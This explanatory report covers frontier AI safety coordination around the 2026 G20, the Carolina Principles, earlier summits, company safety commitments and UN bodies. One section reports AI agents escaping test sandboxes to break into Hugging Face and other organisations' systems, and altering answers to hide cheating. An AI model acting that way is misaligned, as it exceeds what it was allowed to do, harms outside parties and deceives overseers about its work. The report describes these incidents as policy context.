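# Frontier AI safety at the G20: international coordination, the United States and the AI developers

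## What is the disagreement about, and who are the parties?

International coordination on AI safety is the effort by governments, companies and international organisations to agree on how to test, release and restrain the most capable AI systems. In September 2026 that effort produced two different approaches. Ministers of the G20, a forum of the world's major economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and on 2 September endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a non-binding text under which governments would rely on existing laws and write new ones only to fill gaps. Three weeks later the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for common international safety standards. KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White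 House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to put it under a new global structure. The G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

### How the G20 works

The G20's 21 members are the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. India's Ministry of External Affairs states in *Group of Twenty* that the members account for around 85% of the world's output, over 75% of its trade and about two-thirds of its population. (Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, puts the population share at around 80%, which is roughly the result of counting the whole African Union, a member since 2023.) The forum matters for AI largely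 because the United States and China, the two dominant countries in AI development, both belong to it.

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of government have met as the G20 since 2008. One country holds the presidency each year and sets the agenda with help from the previous and next holders, and the three are known as the troika. The United States has the presidency in 2026 and the United Kingdom takes over in 2027. The third member should be South Africa, which presided in 2025, but Asianet Newsable reported that the United States held its first planning meeting without South Africa and invited Poland.

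Most of the G20's work happens below the level of leaders. Their personal envoys, the sherpas, negotiate through the year, while working groups of officials handle particular subjects and ministers issue their own statements. Leaders take up some of these texts. For example, trade ministers meeting in Brasília in October 2024 issued an annex to that year's leaders' declaration, according to the G20 Research Group, which keeps the forum's documents at the University of Toronto. Leaders could also take up the Chapel Hill texts in Miami, but they are free to adopt, trim or ignore what their ministers agreed.

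The G20 decides by consensus, so in principle one member can block a sentence. This helps to explain why qualifiers such as "where appropriate" and "national circumstances" recur in the ministerial statement that the G20 (2026) issued in Chapel Hill. They let governments with very different laws accept the same paragraph. But consensus is a custom, and it has recently weakened. In November 2025 the leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration while the United States stayed away. South Africa's president said that every other member had signed, according to Mail & Guardian's *Breaking with G20 custom, world leaders adopt declaration* (2025).

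The G20's review of its own working methods (G20, 2025) described the forum as informal, which it defined as having no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. The G20 also has no inspectors or court, and it cannot fine a member that ignores a declaration. It produces soft law, which is agreed text that is not legally binding but that governments cite and sometimes copy into their own rules. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) argues that although the G20 cannot create a regulator, its wording becomes the reference point for governments when they act at home.

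The record in finance supports the second half of that argument and complicates the first. In 2009 G20 leaders turned an existing committee into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The following year they backed stricter capital rules for banks, which national authorities then had to put into effect. So the G20 can create or strengthen an international body when its members want one, but the legal force has to come from each member's own law.

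### Frontier AI and the loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later. The developers, meaning the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Much of the current worry is about agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

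Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. The developers who addressed the Security Council warned of both, and of AI concentrating power in too few hands, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reported. A company can limit misuse by refusing dangerous requests and monitoring its customers, but those measures do little about a model that acts against its instructions inside the company's own laboratory.

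In New York the same week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "killer robots", weapons that choose their own targets. This is a third subject, easy to confuse with the other two, but such weapons do not depend on frontier AI. Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that they are technically easy to build.

Another concern is recursive self-improvement, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes as models developing improved versions of themselves on their own. In a partial form that comes earlier, AI systems do much of the work of building the next system, while people still choose the direction and pay for the computers. The worry is a loop in which a model writes code and runs experiments that speed up the development of its successor, and the successor does the same work faster.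 Tests, audits and legislation do not automatically speed up too, so each new generation may leave less time to find out what the last one could do.

### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

The partial form already exists. AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. It can also do things few people expected so soon. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman mentioned this to the Security Council.

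A break-in alarmed governments more. In July OpenAI was evaluating some of its agents inside sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep a test from affecting anything outside. The agents got out, went onto the internet without human supervision and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software online. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

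OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also taken part in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software packages to programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and had changed answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. The Hugging Face case is another reason to doubt that the warnings are just marketing, because the timeline came from the company that suffered the break-in.

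The incident falls short of loss of control as defined above, because it ended and people could reconstruct it afterwards. But a leading developer failed to contain its own agents, and the harm reached another company during a test, before any public release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, responded in July by calling for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. Such testing would catch many dangers, but it would come too late for an accident of this kind if it began only when a company was ready to release a model.

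### Norms, standards, rules and regulators

People who call for "standards" or "regulation" can mean quite different things. There are four levels of strictness, and civil aviation has an example of each.

The lowest is a norm, a shared expectation about conduct, whether or not any law enforces it. Pilots, for example, expect one another to report their own near misses, including those that no law obliges them to report. The next is a technical standard, a written specification for checking whether a product or process meets the expectation. The industry body RTCA publishes one for aircraft software, DO-178C, which sets out how a manufacturer should plan, test and document its code. Manufacturers may use another method, but most follow DO-178C because the authorities accept it as evidence of safety.

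A binding rule goes further because breaking it has legal consequences. For example, a new airliner design needs a type certificate before airlines may carry passengers in it. The top level is a regulator, an organisation that can apply and enforce such rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, can refuse the certificate or ground a fleet.

Aviation also shows that an international organisation need not be a regulator. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts standards that its member states put into their own law, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies designs on behalf of many countries at once, so it is much closer to the kind of AI regulator that people hope for or fear.

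Those who want more oversight often compare AI with aviation. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested that the AI industry judge success as airlines do, by punctual service without crashes, which amounts to a new norm. Amodei asked for much more in June 2026. Public TV reported that he wanted mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models, as with airplanes, and a power to block or reverse the release of those that fail. That would be a binding rule, and somebody would have to hold that power. Hassabis's proposed testing organisation would be a new body, but a national rather than an international one. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private watchdog that polices American brokers under federal oversight, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*.

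The analogy is weakest at the second step. Aviation engineers base their specifications on a century of accidents and know fairly well what a wing must withstand. Nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether an AI model will stay under human control. Amodei himself asked the world's nations to work out how to verify what models can do. Some of the difficulty in agreeing on AI standards is therefore scientific, and would remain even if every government wanted standards.

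### Three separate questions

The debate often merges three questions:

1. Do frontier developers need common safety standards?
2. Should a new body set or enforce them?
3. Should development slow down?

The American position shows why the three questions should be kept separate. In Chapel Hill the United States joined other governments in promoting international standards from existing standards organisations, though for emerging technologies in general and without a safety test for frontier AI. Its answer to the first question is therefore a limited yes. Its answer to the second is a firm no if the body would be international. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He also said that he would not stifle the technology's growth,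 which answers the third question.

The British government wants more on the first point. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that the United Kingdom would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. This would not necessarily require a new institution, since existing organisations could write the standards. France, which convened the Council meeting, said that the international community must now regulate AI. Canada signalled before Chapel Hill that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The United States and China remain divided over whether AI needs global guardrails, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

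The developers' positions also differ. Altman asked for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing warnings, none of which needs an international regulator. He said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei went further on the second and third questions. He has raised the possibility of a global standards body for testing models before release and of a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, but conceded that rival states would find the limit harder to accept than the tests. Bengio thinks that the third question can be addressed without first settling the other two. He told the Council that the companies say they would slow down if they could, and he thinks they are able to.

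The answers affect one another. Altman proposed that companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. A company that could not make the case would have to stop, so this standard could slow development even without a limit on its pace. A regulator, however, might approve models as quickly as companies submitted them. A single company can slow down without an inspector, but rival companies or states that agreed to slow down together would want evidence that the others were complying, and a new or existing organisation would have to collect it.

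## What had governments agreed about frontier AI safety before September 2026?

Between 2019 and the summer of 2026, governments adopted about a dozen joint texts on AI. None gives an international body the power to test a frontier model or halt its development. The most demanding is a voluntary pledge that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Governments paid most attention to frontier safety in 2023 and 2024. Later texts won more signatures but had less to do with safety.

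One of the agreements is a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI. They have some choice in how they apply these duties to private companies, and the treaty contains no specific test for frontier models.

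### From general principles to catastrophic risk

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 with the support of 42 countries. A month later the G20's leaders endorsed a version of them in Osaka, which brought in China, India and Russia. Under the principles, those who build or run AI should keep it transparent, secure and safe, and should be accountable for how it works. The principles cover all AI systems, not just frontier models, and nobody checks whether individual developers follow them. But some of the OECD's work has entered law, since the European Union's AI Act closely follows its definition of an AI system. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm, which is the nearest the principles come to addressing loss of control.

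In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. The code came out of talks that G7 leaders began at their Hiroshima summit. Under its 11 points, developers should, among other things, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, publish what the systems can and cannot do, protect them from theft and share information about incidents. Nobody collected evidence on who followed the code until February 2025, when the OECD opened a public questionnaire. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

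Two days after the G7 published its code, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The signatories said that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but set them no specific duties.

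The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific review, which is still published. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The review gives governments a shared account of the evidence and leaves policy decisions to them.

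Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments examine their models before release. Six months later, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers gave this access voluntarily, and neither institute could have blocked a release.

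### The Seoul commitments

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the first international pledge that set a condition for stopping AI development or deployment. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. One such threshold might be a model's ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. According to the UK government's announcement, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

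*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces clauses in which the companies also promised to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and to give examples of intolerable situations. Governments could advise on the thresholds "as appropriate" but gained no right to approve them, and the signatories named no inspector.

At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, such as help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. The Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds, which would have let companies measure their models against limits they had not written themselves.

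### What the safety institutes did together

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union joined their institutes into an international network, which does not include China. The nine countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

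The network's joint tests were mostly experiments in testing methods. In the first, several institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already released for anyone to download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. Small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the score. The second exercise focused more on languages. In the third, in July 2025, the institutes tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

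This work was useful because two countries cannot enforce the same safety standard if their laboratories get different results from the same model. But the institutes did not set a pass mark, and no release depended on the outcome.

The institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, though the testing has continued. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in December the network took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

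### The turn in Paris

The shift from safety to opportunity had become public at the Paris summit in February 2025, which France hosted with India. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity instead (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He argued that excessive regulation could kill a young industry.

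China signed the Paris AI summit's declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The Journal counted 61 signatories, who agreed to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The declaration placed no new duties on developers.

The two governments gave different reasons for refusing. Vance objected to regulation and to the preoccupation with safety. The British government cited the national interest, and complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* gives a less flattering explanation, that Britain wanted to stay close to the United States and already preferred lighter rules than the EU's. Both may be true. But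 Britain's stated objection on security makes its refusal poor evidence that it had lost interest in AI's dangers.

The declaration had moved away from frontier safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit. According to the Oxford commentary, it dealt with common concerns such as sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. An American signature would therefore have done little for frontier safety. The larger loss was that the summits stopped working towards common limits on severe risk.

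### Johannesburg and New Delhi

The G20 had meanwhile treated AI mainly as an economic development issue. Science and technology ministers meeting under Brazil's presidency in 2024 agreed on AI "for inclusive sustainable development", in the words of the UK government's *G20 Ministerial Declaration* (2024). South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation during its 2025 presidency. That November, leaders meeting in Johannesburg without the United States adopted a declaration supporting an initiative to expand African countries' access to AI skills and computing power. Neither presidency produced a safety test for frontier models. The G20 had no commitment on frontier safety when the United States took over the presidency in 2026 and steered ministers towards the Carolina Principles.

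In February 2026, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopted a declaration with far more supporters than the Bletchley Declaration. Its supporters are 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the United Kingdom, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The declaration mainly covers access to AI, skills, science, energy and economic growth. A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" supports voluntary measures led by industry and a shared online collection of tools and benchmarks. The words "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the text.

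OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian developers were among the companies that made separate promises in New Delhi, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Testing in more languages has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But the companies did not add a stopping rule or an outside check to their Seoul promises.

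Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control in the corridors with greater urgency than ever, but that the official outcome reflected none of this. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

### The G7 in Evian

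The danger returned to the G7 leaders' agenda in June 2026, partly because the United States had just shown how much other countries depended on its models. On 12 June, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two frontier models, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. The leaders met three days later in Evian, France. The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined them for a working session for the first time, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

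The G7 leaders made modest written commitments. In their economic statement, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, and asked a group of cybersecurity experts to share information about frontier models "as appropriate". Bitter reports that the leaders also agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. This came closer to addressing what had been left unfinished at Seoul, but the leaders created no body to carry out the evaluations and required nothing of developers.

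Much of the conversation was about access. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme under which some foreign countries or companies could use advanced American models despite the restrictions. Altman called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* reported an OpenAI official as saying that such standards might help democratic countries keep access to frontier models. The official added that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair.

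Access could give countries a reason, which they lacked at earlier summits, to follow common standards. That incentive would not apply to China, which has its own frontier developers and does not belong to the G7.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, which includes almost every country, agreed without a vote to create two bodies for AI. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both to non-military AI.

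The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and write one main report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger and what governments could do about it, but may not tell them what to do. The panel has no power to inspect laboratories or demand data from companies.

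Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet for up to two days a year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its two chairs write a non-binding summary. The chairs of the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international governance. The Assembly may then reconsider the future of both bodies in a review during the session that begins in September 2027.

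The consensus of 2025 ended in February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Neither body can regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what they might become. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert Russia had nominated.

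The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work. In it, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, and that it might be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger was clear (United Nations, 2026). The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The recurring themes were unequal access to AI, a lack of skills and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. For many of the governments present, lack of access to AI was a more immediate problem than losing control of it. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that Guterres called for a global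 governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must put safety first, above all the safety of children.

### Shanghai

Ten days after Geneva, China held its World AI Conference and a high-level meeting on governance, which ended with a chair's statement (Xinhua, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026). A host can issue such a statement without every participant signing it, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than a joint declaration. Asia Times reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing.

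Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the Evian, Geneva and Shanghai meetings as part of a growing split between the United States and China. The United States was working with its G7 allies and opposing the UN's new bodies, while China was gathering its own partners. Less than three years earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm.

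### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

The Seoul commitments are the best test of what voluntary agreements achieve, because they had a deadline and a product that anyone could look for. By February 2025 four more companies had joined the original 16. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by a research group that evaluates AI models, gives this picture of the 20 signatories as of March 2025, a month after the deadline:

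| Result | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | 2 | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

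Sixty percent of the signatories, including all the leading American developers, had done what they promised. xAI's framework was still a draft. The six signatories that had published nothing faced no penalty. They included all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the leading French developer, although France had hosted the summit by which the frameworks were due.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published three of the 12 frameworks before the Seoul summit began, so those were not a result of the pledge. The other nine came afterwards, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. That timing suggests that a public deadline can get large companies to act even when nobody enforces it.

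The frameworks are weaker on stopping than on publishing. Each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, whether a model has reached that point and whether its safeguards are good enough. Meta's February 2025 framework, among the plainest, said the company would not release a model that posed a "high" risk and would stop developing one that posed a "critical" risk. But it covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not loss of control. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. METR notes that the Federation of American Scientists has criticised such frameworks for vague thresholds and for safeguards that are not cautious enough.

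Companies can also rewrite their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause makes commercial sense because a company that stops alone may lose customers without making the world safer. But if every developer reserved the same right, a release by the least careful developer could lead all the others to loosen their limits.

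## What did the G20 ministers agree in Chapel Hill, and what force does it have?

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers in Chapel Hill endorsed three texts: a general statement on innovation, the Carolina Principles, and a list of objectives on AI skills. None is legally binding. In them, governments agree to rely on existing laws, to write new ones only where those leave a gap, and to weigh the disadvantages of adopting a technology late. The texts contain no commitment on frontier safety and, contrary to some news reports, no request that governments avoid creating new AI regulators.

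### The hosts and the speakers

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, hosted the two-day meeting with Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Rozen (2026), a Reuters journalist who had seen Kratsios's opening speech in advance, reported that countries adopting the principles would agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". A White House official said that the United States would also press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development. Only the first of these two aims appears in the published texts.

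Much of the bargaining took place before the ministers arrived. Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, reported that Kratsios said a G20 working group had completed the principles within a few months. He also told the delegates that adopting the principles would not mean harmonising their legal systems or making their regulators alike.

Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke by video on the first day, according to Rozen and Whittington. Musk criticised the European Union's technology rules. Zuckerberg asked governments not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hassabis asked the G20 to set up safety tests for AI systems, but the ministers' texts include no such tests.

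Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were on the programme for the second day. Huang told reporters that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg article published by The Star. The article counted Altman among the executives who supported the American call for light regulation. Three weeks later he asked the Security Council for common safety standards. The two positions are compatible if he wants a few agreed standards for frontier models and little other regulation, but ministers looking for industry's view could easily have heard only the call for light regulation.

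### Who took part

China sent its science minister, Yin Hejun, and a vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua. On the first afternoon, Kratsios told reporters that China had signed the principles, but he did not give them a copy. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese business news report, described the joint statement as preparation for the leaders' summit. Jiang argued at the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards, but none of the three texts mentions the UN.

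South Africa is a G20 member but was almost certainly absent from Chapel Hill. In April its finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, said that the United States had not accredited his country for that month's finance talks. Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026) describes this as an effective exclusion for the rest of the year. Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings* reports that three weeks after the Chapel Hill meeting the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, was still complaining that other members had not spoken up about South Africa's exclusion from the American meetings.

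South Africa's exclusion affects what "consensus" means here, because a host can reach unanimity more easily if it can keep a member out. IANS (2026) quoted Lutnick as saying that "all 20 countries" had agreed. The G20 has 21 members, so he was either using the forum's name loosely or counting everyone except South Africa. In the texts, the ministers described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which is accurate either way. The agreement still covers the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, and so every government with a leading frontier developer on its territory.

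### The ministerial statement

The longest text is the ministerial statement. Its six "pillars" cover innovation policy, the use of AI in public services, worker training, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains.

Much of this is ordinary economic policy. For example, governments aim to find promising uses of AI in public services such as health care and education, try them on a small scale, measure the results and expand the ones that work. On intellectual property, ministers recognised both authors' copyright and the legal exceptions that some countries allow, and left disputes over AI to each member's own law. They also hope that AI can compare different countries' technical standards, so that exporters do not have to test the same product twice.

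The pillar on standards comes closest to frontier safety. In it, ministers encouraged one another to "advance measurement science for AI", which could include better ways of testing whether a model is dangerous. They also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumer choice is a sensible way to decide between chatbots, but it offers little protection to people who are not customers, such as the staff of Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems in July.

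The word "safety" occurs once in the three texts. It is in a passage about comparing test data for products that countries trade.

### The Carolina Principles

The G20 text of the Carolina Principles lists 24 aims in three parts, covering a technology's path from the laboratory to the market. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in it. Kratsios had argued that governments should not treat each new technology as an entirely new policy problem, and the principles apply equally to AI, drones and quantum computers.

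The first part, on research and development, has seven aims. Governments would fund basic research, attract private investors and cut the paperwork for grants. They would also preserve what scientists learned from projects that ended early, so that others could use it.

The second part has eight aims for getting an invention tested and sold. One is to offer regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company try out a product under supervision while relaxing some of the usual rules. Another is to consider faster approval for pilot projects, on the grounds that "supervised environments carry lower risk". Ministers endorsed that phrase six weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. That was a closed computing environment and a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, but both depend on supervision working. It is fair to assume that supervision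 works for most technologies, but a safety test for frontier AI would have to establish this, among other things.

The third part, on adoption, has nine aims. Six of them concern regulation and produced most of the headlines. Under these, governments aim to:

- apply "existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks" where appropriate, so that a medical regulator, for instance, would handle AI in medicine;
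- focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address";
- give companies clear and stable rules, using existing law where possible;
- promote standards that specify a result and leave companies free to choose the method;
- revise rules that no longer suit the technology;
- consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors".

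Kratsios gave commercial drones as an example of a gap that needs new rules, according to IANS. Existing aviation rules were not written for large fleets of drones delivering parcels.

Opportunity cost is what people lose by not doing something. If a regulator spends a year checking a tool that detects cancer, the opportunity cost includes the help patients would have received from it that year. Musk told the meeting that AI would probably enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year. On that rough guess, delaying the whole gain by a month would cost about $2 trillion. Most safety rules would cost much less because they wouldn't delay all uses of AI at once. The principles contain no matching aim to estimate the losses from adopting a technology too early.

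A sentence near the beginning applies to all 24 aims and also appears in the ministerial statement. In it, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" when they govern new technologies, while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". This wording protects each country's freedom to make its own rules and keeps international talks open, but doesn't commit anyone to reaching an agreement.

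The order of the three parts leaves a gap in the coverage of frontier AI. Nearly all the aims about regulation come under adoption, when people start to use a finished product. The break-in at Hugging Face happened at an earlier stage, while OpenAI was still evaluating its agents. The aims for that stage are mostly about money, facilities and speed, though they briefly mention "responsible experimentation" and "appropriate risk management".

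### The AI Prosperity Objectives

The third text, the AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026), is about skills and jobs. Its nine objectives include apprenticeships, training at work, industry-funded doctoral programmes, and age-appropriate AI lessons for children. Companies and universities can support the objectives through a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact. Its closest reference to safety is a line about helping teachers understand what AI systems can do and how to use them responsibly.

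### Did ministers agree not to create new regulators?

Ministers expressed a preference for existing legal frameworks. That preference is about laws, so a government could follow it and still decide that a gap in the law needs a new agency. The Bloomberg article in The Star reported that under the Carolina Principles countries should "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance", but no such sentence appears in the principles, the statement or the skills objectives.

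The phrase resembles the aim that the White House official described before the meeting, and it may have come from a briefing or an earlier draft. If people mistake it for part of the agreement, they could accuse a government that wants to set up an AI regulator of breaking a promise it did not make.

Rozen and Whittington reported on the first day that signatories had agreed to avoid "entirely new regulations for AI" and to concentrate on new situations. This is closer to the published wording but slightly overstates it, because the aim is to focus new rules on gaps, with no limit on how large a gap may be. The trade publication MeriTalk described the principles as favouring "flexible, risk-based regulation". Flexibility is in the principles, but "risk-based" comes from the other two texts.

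### What the United States gained and what others kept

The United States got other governments, including China and Russia, to join a common text that accepts much of its approach: using existing laws before writing new ones, letting industry lead on standards, and considering what is lost through delay. Lutnick said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) that the agreement would give entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas". American negotiators can also use some of the trade language. Ministers agreed to look for and address "unnecessary data localization mandates", which are laws requiring companies to keep data inside a country, and "overly burdensome permitting processes".

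Other governments kept several phrases that support a more cautious policy. In the statement and the skills objectives, for example, ministers backed "sector-specific, risk-based approaches". Risk-based regulation places stricter duties on more dangerous uses. In both texts, however, the phrase refers to the deployment of AI, not its development.

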